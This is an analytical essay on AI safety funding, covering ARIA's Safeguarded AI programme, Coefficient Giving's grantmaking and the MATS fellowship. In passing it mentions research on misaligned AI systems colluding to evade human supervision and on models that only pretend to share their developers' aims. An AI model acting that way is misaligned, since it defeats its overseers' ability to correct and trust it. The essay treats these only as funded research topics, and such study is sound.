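In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis from May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for changing course: AI had advanced faster than expected, and countries were less likely to agree in time to use it only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple argued similarly on the podcast that China's effort to build its own chipmaking equipment had ended any realistic chance of an agreement to slow down, because Chinese leaders could reasonably expect to catch up.

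Ammann moved the £18 million into tooling, which now had a wider purpose. Large numbers of AI agents would use the tools to produce software, hardware designs and scientific models, along with proofs that these are correct. The first applications would be in cybersecurity.

DARPA had set a precedent with HACMS, a programme that built software components with formal proofs of their security. The components withstood expert attackers when installed on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the effort needed for such proofs had grown quickly with the size of the software, and Ammann hoped AI could change this. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Her appointment may have helped the idea, although Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall before she took the job.

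The eight cybersecurity projects received £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each, which is about 17 times the average for the theory projects. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has since opened a rolling call for more teams, which will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. According to a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, funding is £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

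These figures are hard to fit into the £59 million budget. The money for theory, software and cybersecurity comes to £39.7 million, and the £18 million that Ammann moved brings the total to £57.7 million. That leaves £1.3 million for the nine application teams, the social scientists, the teams that wrote machine-learning proposals and any new cybersecurity projects. Either ARIA has spent less than it announced on some of this work or the budget has grown.

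### Results so far

When Dalrymple described the programme's progress in July 2026, most of what it had funded was still theory. The theorists' joint document had grown to hundreds of pages and was due out in September. Programmers had started on Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many AI agents work on them together. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027, as originally planned, but outsiders could not yet try any tools for modelling the physical world.

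One application team, led by the start-up HASH, had made more progress with its users than with any AI system. It had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and identified where AI might help. This was useful groundwork of the kind the first phase was meant to produce. The second phase would have funded turning such work into products.

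### Whether anyone can build the world model

The main technical objection to Dalrymple's plan is that a proof can be correct and the system can still fail if the world model leaves something out. If the farm's water tank has no lid and the model omits rain, a storm can make the tank overflow despite the proof. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, told Dalrymple that he could not see how to become confident enough in a world model to rely on it, and that the method seemed to move his uncertainty elsewhere.

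Dalrymple replied that a world model does not have to predict what will happen. Nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but it may be possible to prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. A model can also leave some causes unspecified. The farmer's model could allow for an inflow of up to 20 litres a minute from unknown sources, and the proof would then cover rain up to that rate even if nobody had thought of it. But if the allowance is too large, either no controller can meet the specification or the only one that can will keep the tank half empty.

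He also argued that scientific laws are usually simple and well tested, at least at the scale of power grids and factories. Engineering designs and the proofs that they work can be very complicated, but the proofs rest on assumptions that scientists can read and check. He admitted that auditing all the relevant science might take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists.

This reply is strongest where physics determines the outcome and much weaker for problems such as epidemics, which were on Dalrymple's list of possible applications and depend heavily on how people behave. His thesis partly addressed this by favouring applications that scientists already understand well. It also called for monitors that compare the real world with the model while a system is running. In the example, a monitor would raise the alarm if the water kept rising after the valve had closed. That might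 save the tank, but a warning is less useful when damage happens quickly or cannot be undone.

So the method probably suits some valuable but limited uses. Dalrymple himself estimated that only 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify precisely enough to give safely to a contained superintelligent system.

The objection largely does not apply to cybersecurity, because software is already a precise set of instructions and proofs about it need far fewer assumptions about the outside world. Cybersecurity is therefore a sensible place to look for early results, but success there would not show that anyone can model a power grid or a hospital well enough to trust an AI system with it.

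### Whether the cancellations were a failure

Cancelling the machine-learning organisation looks like the programme-director model working as intended. Dalrymple had learned something that made a large grant less valuable, and ARIA acted on it before spending the £18 million. Most funders would have found it easier to pick the best application and hope it worked out. ARIA kept the money in the programme and explained its decision publicly, whereas UK AISI gave no reason when it dropped its second round.

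Unlike Superalignment, the programme also continued after losing its founder as director. Ammann had helped run Safeguarded AI since before it began, and the tooling teams kept their contracts and objectives.

Dropping the second phase of applications is harder to defend as follow-through. Dalrymple called for AI systems that could safely control things like power grids, and that phase was the main test of whether anyone could build and use them. Faster AI progress makes such systems more urgent. ARIA may be right that secure software will do more good in the time available, but people paid to verify Android code are working on a different problem from the one in the original thesis.

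Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, and the programme is due to end that December.

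## Coefficient Giving's open calls and the shortage of grantmakers and founders

Unlike ARIA, which hired a director to pursue a single plan, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) supports hundreds of AI safety projects. The foundation has tried both open calls and active grantmaking. In February 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million of technical research. In January 2026 it closed a separate call on AI governance so that its staff could spend more time filling gaps themselves, including by recruiting founders. Its staff say they have more money than they have time to give away well. Several people who have seen the foundation turn away job applicants find that hard to believe.

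### A call that was easy to answer

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas and was open to people who had never worked on any of them.

Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which the foundation aimed to answer within two weeks. ARIA's machine-learning competition, by comparison, required 30 to 50 pages. A short first step saves a lot of work when most applicants will be rejected. Suppose 1,000 people apply and each spends 40 hours writing a full proposal, for a total of 40,000 hours. If each first spends two hours on a summary and the funder invites 200 to continue, the total falls to 10,000 hours. The funder's staff also have 800 fewer long documents to read.

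The list of areas largely divided the problem into tasks. One area was testing whether misaligned AI systems could work together to get around human supervision, especially in arrangements like debate. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a companion guide, describes every area in detail. A newcomer could start from a suggested project instead of guessing what the foundation meant by safety.

The foundation starred its eight favourite areas, including experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It marked with daggers three areas where it would be hard to persuade: conceptual work on AI risk, more transparent model designs, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Researchers could see what was eligible and where their chances were best, unlike some applicants to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition.

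Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million. A professor whose students already had salaries could ask only for compute, and a more ambitious applicant could ask for a new institute, though the foundation set a higher bar for institutes. People could apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money, because the foundation wanted to gauge demand. The foundation told some applicants to revise and resubmit, and the later version of the call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), gave them until 15 July, three months after the original deadline.

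The call made some kinds of research much easier to propose than others. The foundation admitted that the list favoured areas its evaluators already knew. It also argued that controlling superintelligent systems would probably take fundamental research, yet it marked new approaches to that problem with a dagger. This was sensible, since unusual proposals are the hardest to judge. But the short form and the list were less helpful to a researcher whose idea nobody on the staff understood. Multi-agent safety, which specialists had rated highly, was not one of the 21 areas, although some of the listed work concerned messages between models.

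The foundation also seems to have found the work slower than it expected. At first it aimed to decide within about two months of an application. It later promised a decision within about two months of the full proposal, which an applicant would send some weeks after first applying.

### How much the foundation spent

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published how many people answered the call, which projects won, or which areas attracted few good proposals. The call was partly an experiment to measure demand, so other funders could have used this information. The available figures cover the foundation's spending as a whole.

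| Part of the foundation's work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by the technical AI safety team | $40 million | Over $140 million | No figure found |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

The technical team's figures come from *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a late 2025 post by Jake Mendel, one of the team's grantmakers. The broader totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The call's $40 million was as much as the technical team had given in the entire previous year. The $12 million that Transformer reported when the British fund opened presumably covered a narrower category. If the foundation spent what it planned, the call accounted for less than a third of the team's 2025 grants.

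Mendel's team had three people investigating grants, so each was responsible for about $47 million that year. He says he spends most of his time getting better proposals rather than choosing among those that arrive. He writes calls for proposals, suggests research agendas to promising people, and encourages applicants to aim higher.

His best example began with a request from Jason Gross for $10,000 to buy compute for one experiment. Mendel talked to Gross several times, then to Rajashree Agrawal as well, and eventually gave the pair $1 million to try something larger. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving software correct, a subject ARIA's programme later turned to. Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to set such a large goal without the grant. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group at Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator.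 The valuation shows that investors liked Theorem, but not that it has made AI safer.

A colleague of Mendel's added that without him the foundation would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else on the team knew those areas as well. This helps explain the bias in the list of 21 areas. A foundation can write a good call only on subjects that someone there understands, so the research it can ask for depends partly on whom it has hired.

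### Muehlhauser's case for more grantmakers

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advertisement that also argued the claim in its title. The foundation expected to give around $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funder, and was also advising dozens of other funders. For comparison, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of just over $1 billion for all its causes in 2025, including global health and animal welfare.

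Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the foundation would usually hold the money for another year. The delay he describes matters most to people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, as many of the foundation's staff do.

He also argued that money and applications were not enough, because important gaps had drawn no good applications. His earlier post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lists some of these gaps. Nobody suitable had proposed to advise governments in many important but neglected countries, to build software that stops thieves from copying a model, or to develop ways for rival companies and countries to calm a crisis. In May he added two more needs, a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

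Coefficient Giving responded by doing more active grantmaking and closing its call for proposals on AI governance. The *Request for Proposals* had covered six subjects, including law, international agreements and company policy. According to the closure notice, staff would spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough people to do that and keep the call open.

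The call's rules may have contributed to the shortage of founders. Coefficient Giving discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, and generally preferred researchers with a track record and the backing of an established institution. Applicants could still propose a new organisation to run a focused project, but someone hoping to build a large one had good reason to look elsewhere. The rules are a less likely cause of other gaps. For example, the call listed an AI incident database as something Coefficient Giving would fund, but better incident tracking was still on Muehlhauser's list of gaps in late 2025.

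### Why recruiting a founder takes so long

When a good organisation asks for more money, a grantmaker can start from its past results, plans and budget. Active grantmaking starts with none of these. The grantmaker first has to decide which missing project matters most, which means reading, talking to researchers and officials, and learning who already does related work. Then the grantmaker outlines an organisation, looks for a person who could run it, and persuades that person to leave a job. The plan usually changes to suit the founder. If the candidate says no, the search begins again, and the foundation has spent weeks without making a grant.

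The resulting grant may also be small. The governance call typically offered new grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year. In a made-up example, a grantmaker spends two weeks renewing a $5 million grant and twenty weeks starting a new organisation with $1 million. That is $2.5 million per week of work for the renewal and $50,000 for the new organisation. The gap narrows after a few years if the new organisation does well, because its own renewals will be larger and quicker.

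Funding comes much faster when the founder is famous. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, 12 days after first talking to him. He plans an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The foundation also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant is roughly four times the size of the British fund that Irving's institute had set up. Few of the gaps on Muehlhauser's list have a founder as obvious as Tsimerman or Irving.

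One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought everything depended on whether active grantmaking works, and had not seen good evidence that it does. Another, who had some experience with incubators, thought founding one organisation yourself was usually better than persuading other people to found two, because a vision is hard to convey and most people with enough talent are already doing something useful.

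There is little public evidence. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to discuss. He had worked on Muehlhauser's team for two and a half years and had just left for another funder. His examples include Theorem and the MATS research fellowship, which received its first $250,000 from the foundation in 2019, when it was a student side project. But the MATS students already had their idea, and Gross had asked for Theorem's funding himself. These examples show that a grantmaker can make a small project much larger. They are weaker evidence that a grantmaker can identify a gap, find a stranger to fill it, and end up with an organisation that works.

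### Scott Alexander's five organisations

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants himself, asked Muehlhauser why well-known organisations still needed money if millions were going unspent for lack of staff. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Making five large grants to familiar groups should not take many grantmakers.

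Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why an organisation the foundation likes might still have a gap in its budget:

- It may want money from other funders, so that it doesn't depend on one.
- It could use more money, but with less benefit than the foundation expects from its other grants.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't reconsider every grantee every few months.
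- It may be in the queue for renewal, with nobody free to look at it.

Only the last two are about staff time, so hiring more grantmakers would not fix the shortage of money for an organisation in either of the other positions. Another commenter pointed out that the foundation had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as generously as he wanted.

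Alexander also brought up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the technology investor Jaan Tallinn funds. Its temporary evaluators, who sometimes include Alexander, spend a month or two investigating applicants and then direct millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and the fund should stop if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser answered that the fund nearly always makes grants in response to applications, whereas his own team would spend most of its new staff time on strategy and active grantmaking. He also knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him less keen on them, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen differently. These are good reasons not to have someone who will leave in six weeks search for founders, but weaker reasons not to use temporary evaluators for ordinary applications, which would free permanent staff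 for the search.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a table of funders that relies on many estimates, lists 226 public grants and 70 AI safety staff for Coefficient Giving in 2025, or about three grants per person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants with eight staff, or about eleven per person. This rough comparison is unfair to Coefficient Giving, because it leaves out grants that are not public and because the Survival and Flourishing Fund may get much of its work from people outside its staff count. Still, Coefficient Giving clearly spends more staff time on each decision.

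Dustin Moskovitz, who set up Good Ventures with Cari Tuna and is one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, has helped pay for the quicker method. According to the bulletin, he is among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, announced in 2026. The fund uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection process, plans four rounds a year, and expects to give about $20 million that year.

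Alexander also runs a grants programme for all kinds of projects. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications. It turned down some good ideas because nobody could study them deeply enough to feel comfortable paying for them.

### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Grantmakers hardly seem scarce by another commenter's estimate. Hazell had estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. The commenter assumed 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 people working on AI safety, a projection from McAleese's count, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, there are about three organisations per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants.

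One of Muehlhauser's colleagues, speaking personally, replied on the same thread that the ratio should count everyone who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them, because grantmakers also bring newcomers into the field. Renewals take time too, because a grantmaker may help a group to hire, question its strategy or suggest a new area. For example, one colleague had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent security problems and on new programmes to address them.

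The commenter was not convinced. They argued that the ratio of grantmakers to workers must matter, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, some of the grantmakers should surely do research instead. They also argued that the number of people who could work on AI safety with enough funding is useless as a measure, because it is close to the whole population.

Both objections are fair, but neither ratio measures how much one more grantmaker would add. A better measure is the number of good proposals that nobody has time to examine. Hazell says that while he was at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals rejected or left waiting too long because there were too few staff. He gives no count, and he made the claim while recruiting for his profession. A table of applications by waiting time and reason for rejection would settle much of the argument.

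### More than 1,500 applicants

Muehlhauser wrote that the foundation had extended its deadline because of "insufficient applications". A commenter later posted a rejection email for the same jobs, which said more than 1,500 people had applied. Readers who had spent hours on such applications were angry. One accused the whole field of complaining about a shortage of people while turning them away in large numbers.

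The jobs also covered biosecurity, and a large applicant pool may contain few strong candidates. According to the email, the strongest candidates already knew the field, proposed projects that showed good judgement, and reasoned well about uncertain benefits and costs in a short written test. Mendel said nobody else was still under consideration when he got his offer. He thought that most people with enough technical knowledge preferred to stay in research, and that some excellent researchers were unsuited to grantmaking.

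The foundation therefore lacks people whom it both trusts with tens of millions of dollars and has time to supervise. Alexander had understood from Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Hazell later explained that this applied to managers, and Muehlhauser named four colleagues, Hazell among them, who had joined early in their careers and were soon granting large sums. But the foundation can take on only so many beginners before it needs another manager. A manager can check a junior researcher's paper before it appears, but a grant decision is harder to check quickly. *How to turn money into AI safety?* had made a similar argument about research groups years earlier, and it seems to apply equally to their funders.

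Critics replied that the foundation should hire somewhat weaker candidates, because even an average grant is better than leaving the money unspent. Mendel said his team would lower its standards slightly. He feared that lowering them further would do lasting harm, but admitted that his team might be making the wrong choice. Hazell thought the foundation had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

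A bad grant can also do more harm than leaving the money unspent. One commenter cited the foundation's old grant to OpenAI, which looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. That example supports caution with grants that could speed up dangerous AI, but it hardly explains the same caution about a small university research project.

One commenter proposed a programme in which evaluators would start with very small grants and get bigger budgets if they chose well. Another reader, who thought Mendel's colleagues did not understand the hardest alignment problems, suggested giving experienced researchers money to pass on while they kept their jobs. The foundation does train beginners, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows to help Mendel's team investigate grants and plan new organisations.

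### Spending more without many more people

The foundation's spending later in 2026 gives some evidence about how tightly staff numbers had limited it. In August alone it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. It did this partly by simplifying its procedures. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and staff have cut steps that caused delays. The foundation also made much larger grants, and most of its grants above $20 million for AI and other catastrophic risks date from 2026.

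Much of the money is going to people the foundation already knows. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. With the money for Irving's organisation, the total for the three groups is about $300 million. Alexander was therefore partly right that the foundation could give large sums to people it already knew without needing many grantmakers.

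These grants do not by themselves help neglected countries or crisis communication, and Muehlhauser's argument is stronger in those areas. Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Staff time plausibly limits its search for new projects, but is less likely to limit the total amount of money it can spend.

### Where founders might come from

Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders are scarce too, but thought grantmakers could find more by spending more time looking. Much of his team's success had come from people outside its usual circle. Others have argued that the field itself discourages people from starting organisations.

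Marius Hobbhahn argued for more AI safety organisations in 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Based on his own hiring and the rejections he saw elsewhere, he guessed that two to twenty times as many people could do useful work as existing groups had room for. The higher figure included people who would first need up to six months and a decent mentor. He didn't consider independent research a substitute, because most people want colleagues and a steady salary. He suggested that funders offer small groups a standard package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year.

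Hobbhahn thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new groups failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have had no job in AI safety and would leave with more experience. He expected critics to say that research ideas and mentors were the real shortage, and answered that people learn to lead research by doing it and that a new group can begin by repeating and extending other people's experiments. Apollo's growth supports his view, but he was a confident founder with a clear subject, so it doesn't show how often less prepared groups would succeed.

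In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, attributed the shortage of founders to status. Researchers get more respect, better pay and easier access to the offices where funders and advisers meet, so ambitious newcomers have good reason to write papers instead of starting organisations. People who worry about AI disasters also tend to be more cautious and sceptical than the typical founder. Kidd added that funders had sometimes deliberately held back young organisations for fear that rapid growth would lower standards. He acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest, as a founder himself, and less evidence than he would like.

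Habryka agreed that more people should start organisations but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. He said the most prominent founders in AI safety had started OpenAI and Anthropic, companies he thinks make the danger worse. He also argued that anyone who only wanted the field to grow could send people to existing large employers.

Habryka's deeper worry was that an AI safety group can satisfy its funders and customers without making anything safer, whereas a normal start-up learns from its customers whether its product is any good. He therefore wanted founders who had thought hard about the whole problem and shown it in their writing. He feared that young people whom funders simply encouraged to start something would end up selling training tasks to the big AI companies.

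He also doubted that funders could admit many more applicants and filter out the weak ones later. He expected that people who want to stay in the field would learn to look suitable, and that some would resent the funders who rejected them, so every signal of quality would become less reliable.

Kidd answered by citing other founders, including those of Redwood, METR and Apollo. He knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that sold training tasks, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that such businesses had only recently become very profitable and that many more would follow. Kidd's count also measures intentions better than results, because an organisation can promote safety without achieving much. His stronger point is that founders who never write for the public can test a plan privately with people who know the subject.

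Several incubators now help people start organisations. Kidd lists Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, the Constellation Incubator and Halcyon Futures, among others. He says Halcyon has helped launch Goodfire, an interpretability company, as well as Transluce, Lucid Computing, AIUC, AVERI, Seismic and Fathom. That help could have been anything from a first grant to an introduction, so it is hard to say how many would exist without Halcyon. Habryka was much more pessimistic about them and offered to bet on how they would turn out after five years, with a small panel as judge.

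Kidd had asked funders for calls aimed explicitly at new organisations, with examples of what they wanted. Coefficient Giving now has one, *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders. The foundation had closed another open call to make time for recruiting, and it is using Project Tailwind to help with that work. It has also added talent scouts, a reward for successful introductions, direct approaches to candidates, and events where people present their plans.

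### Going to the academics directly

Funders can avoid some of the difficulty of finding a founder by approaching an existing research group. *Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 essay inspired by wartime research, argues that AI safety funders rely too much on application forms. It says they should decide what they need, find academics who work on something close to it, and ask what it would take for a whole group to change direction.

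The essay's example is two cryptographers, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied what it calls a "covert adversary", someone willing to cheat but anxious to avoid getting caught. Researchers who design ways to check compliance with AI agreements have adopted the idea, since a country that signs one might behave similarly. The essayist found no public sign that an AI safety funder had offered Aumann or Lindell money to do more of this work.

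Funders may have approached them privately. Offers that academics decline rarely become public. Mendel also says he presents research agendas to promising people, and the foundation's grant to Tsimerman is meant to bring in other mathematicians. So the essay probably understates how much of this outreach happens, at least at Coefficient Giving.

The proposal is still a good way to save staff time. An established group has a leader, students, and a university that already handles its payroll, and a funder can judge it by years of published work. The risk, as with the 2015 grants, is that the professor relabels existing work. Only a grantmaker who knows the subject well would notice, and few people with that knowledge want to leave research for grantmaking.

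## The MATS fellowship, prizes and the shortage of mentors

The researchers who know a subject well enough to judge grants are also the people newcomers need as mentors. MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship, matches them with newcomers for about three months and handles most of the other work for the mentors. It began as a pilot with about five participants, including Ryan Kidd, who now helps run it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2026, Kidd said MATS had had 446 fellows since the pilot.

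MATS now rejects about 19 out of 20 applicants. Critics disagree about whether it picks the right people and the right problems, and some think the field needs organisers more than researchers. Others want to offer prizes, so that nobody has to wait for a mentor.

### How a mentor's problem gets a researcher

The process starts with the mentors, who propose the problems. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 researchers applied to mentor at MATS. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had room for 80. Its staff don't know every branch of the field, so they recruited 12 advisers from research nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders to rate the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. The programme had 38 mentors and 77 fellows in the end.

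MATS chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". Several of the advisers it later named, including Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris, have also been mentors. MATS ignores advisers' ratings of themselves, but advisers can still favour people whose work resembles their own.

Applicants first fill out a form that takes an hour or two. MATS then asks the more promising ones to provide references, take coding or work tests, or do interviews, depending on the mentor. Nanda, who works on interpretability, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research problem and present what they find.

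About 2,200 people applied to the MATS fellowship for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest. About 600 then applied to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers. These figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to use the programme's own records. Some of its written conclusions contradict its tables, which are more reliable.

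Fellows then work on a project for 10 to 12 weeks. In 2023, MATS said that mentors often had only an hour or two a week to discuss technical questions. MATS staff help with the rest, including working out what to ask the mentor. They don't share what fellows tell them with the people who evaluate fellows, because a fellow who needs a mentor's endorsement may not want to admit to being stuck.

For winter 2027, MATS offered a stipend of $19,200, free housing and food, and $24,000 of compute. Kidd said that most fellows had spent well under the earlier compute budget of $12,000, so a lack of compute rarely holds these projects back.

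About three-quarters of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS decides who can stay based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. If every fellow does three months and three-quarters of them do six more, 60% of fellows' total time at MATS comes after the original project.

### How quickly the odds got worse

In summer 2022, when anyone could first apply, MATS accepted 33% of applicants. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of those who submitted the first form, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Kidd gave these figures in the discussion of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*. He added that MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

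A programme's acceptance rate falls whenever applications grow faster than places, even if the programme is expanding quickly. Suppose a hypothetical fellowship starts with 1,000 applicants and 100 places, and each year gets 50% more applications and adds 25% more places. After one year, its acceptance rate falls from 10% to about 8.3%.

| Year | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
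| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 125 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2,250 | 156 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 3,375 | 195 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 5,063 | 244 | 4.8% |

The MATS fellowship accepts almost two and a half times as many people as it did four years earlier, but it rejects more than five times as many, and an applicant's chance of getting in has halved.

The odds of getting into MATS fell faster than this. For them to drop from 33% to 4.3% in three years, applications per place had to roughly double every year. The recent increase has been slower. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, counts 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, a rise of 52%. Over the same year the programme grew by 22%, from 98 fellows (MATS's *Summer 2025*) to 120 (MATS's *Summer 2026*).

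Kidd argues that the field is failing to use the people who want to join it, because applications are growing faster than the number of working researchers. In the first version of his essay, he put the growth in mentor applications at 1.5x a year. In a later version, he put it at 2.2x, and the growth in applications from would-be fellows at 1.8x. The number of working researchers, he says, grows only 1.25x a year.

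The 2.2 figure is plausible for the most recent year he could have counted. For winter 2026, Kidd gave only the acceptance rate, 27%. If MATS accepted about as many mentors as the 57 it had in summer 2025, it received about 210 applications, 2.4 times the 87 it received a year earlier. Growth over a longer period may well have been slower, and on the podcast Kidd put it at around 1.5.

The 1.8 for fellows looks high, because completed applications grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, from 1,184 in summer 2024 to 2,210 in summer 2026. The number of people who only filled in the first form may have grown faster, though.

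The 1.25 figure is the weakest of the three. Kidd said on the podcast that it came from McAleese's unreliable growth curve for the whole field. McAleese's totals imply growth nearer 1.4, about the same as for completed applications to MATS. Kidd also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. Many people still fail to get in, but the gap between applicants and jobs is probably not widening as fast as his essay suggests.

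### Whether mentors are really scarce

MATS turns away many would-be mentors, which is odd given that people in the field complain of a mentor shortage. One reader called the 87 mentor applications "wild", having assumed that senior researchers were too busy.

MATS chose its rating cut-offs partly to arrive at about 80 fellows, and could have set them lower with more money, housing and staff. The ratings therefore can't establish the obvious explanation, that many people are willing to mentor but few would be good at it. By summer 2026 MATS had 100 mentors, up from 57 the summer before, and the number of fellows per mentor had fallen from 1.7 to 1.2. In 2026 it also moved from two programmes a year to three, according to MATS (2026).

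The shortage seems to be worse after the fellowship, when alumni look for work. Kidd said employers have the money and need to hire, but every new hire takes up some of a manager's time. By his account, some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and one at Anthropic had 18. Employers therefore want people who need little supervision and can soon supervise others.

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reaches much the same conclusion. It draws on John Teichman's interviews with hiring managers. Teichman, who works at MATS, found that organisations without enough experienced researchers hire only juniors who can work independently. A fellowship can help someone meet that standard, but it does not supply the manager they will need in their next job.

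Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's minimum estimate of the size of the entire field. Some will go back to university or have taken part while doing something else. Even so, existing organisations probably couldn't employ most of them.

Zurek also reports, from unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. In those programmes the number of mentors can't be the only limit. Either too few applicants are good enough, or the selection process rejects some who are.

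The unsigned analysis gives some reason to doubt MATS's selection process. Applicants' scores on a standard coding test helped predict whether MATS would admit them, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to how highly mentors rated their work. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

This is partly a statistical effect, because MATS had already rejected most people with low scores, and test scores are less informative within a group who all did well. But a process this noisy, with room for only one applicant in 20, almost certainly rejects many people who would have done as well as those who got in.

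### What alumni would have done without MATS

Kidd said that 80% of all MATS fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, although he counted some independent researchers who live on grants. MATS now says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field. The later figure includes people who have had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that alumni are doing worse. According to Zurek, about 10% of alumni have founded AI safety organisations.

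These figures can't show how much difference MATS made. It usually picks people who have already done some research, and many of them would have found similar work without it. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, one replied that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. An answer about Timaeus, another research organisation that alumni founded, began "Very hard to say".

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills should help the field by leading to better research, but a stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job instead of another. Successful alumni are also more likely to answer such a survey.

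MATS could better estimate its effect on careers by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. It put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026. Suppose that, two years later, 80% of the fellows work in AI safety, and so do 60% of the waitlisted applicants who were never admitted. If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, the programme accounts for only 20 of the 80 fellows in every 100 who work in the field.

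Work at an AI company can also increase the danger from AI. One estimate puts about 30 alumni of several fellowships, or 4.5%, in roles outside the safety teams at leading AI companies.

### Kidd and Habryka on the quality of fellows

Kidd and Oliver Habryka, who disagreed about founders, also disagree about whether MATS fellows are getting better. Kidd said the standard had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka thought the typical fellow had obviously got worse. He claimed that by the end of a programme, half the fellows couldn't really say why AI might threaten human survival.

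Kidd answered that acceptance rates had fallen and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all risen. Habryka replied that falling acceptance rates fitted his worry about applicants who learn to look suitable. He took the mentors' ratings more seriously, but guessed that they had risen because MATS had found more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skills, and fellows who had them. Kidd largely accepted that description and thought the change was good, though he rejected the claim about half the fellows.

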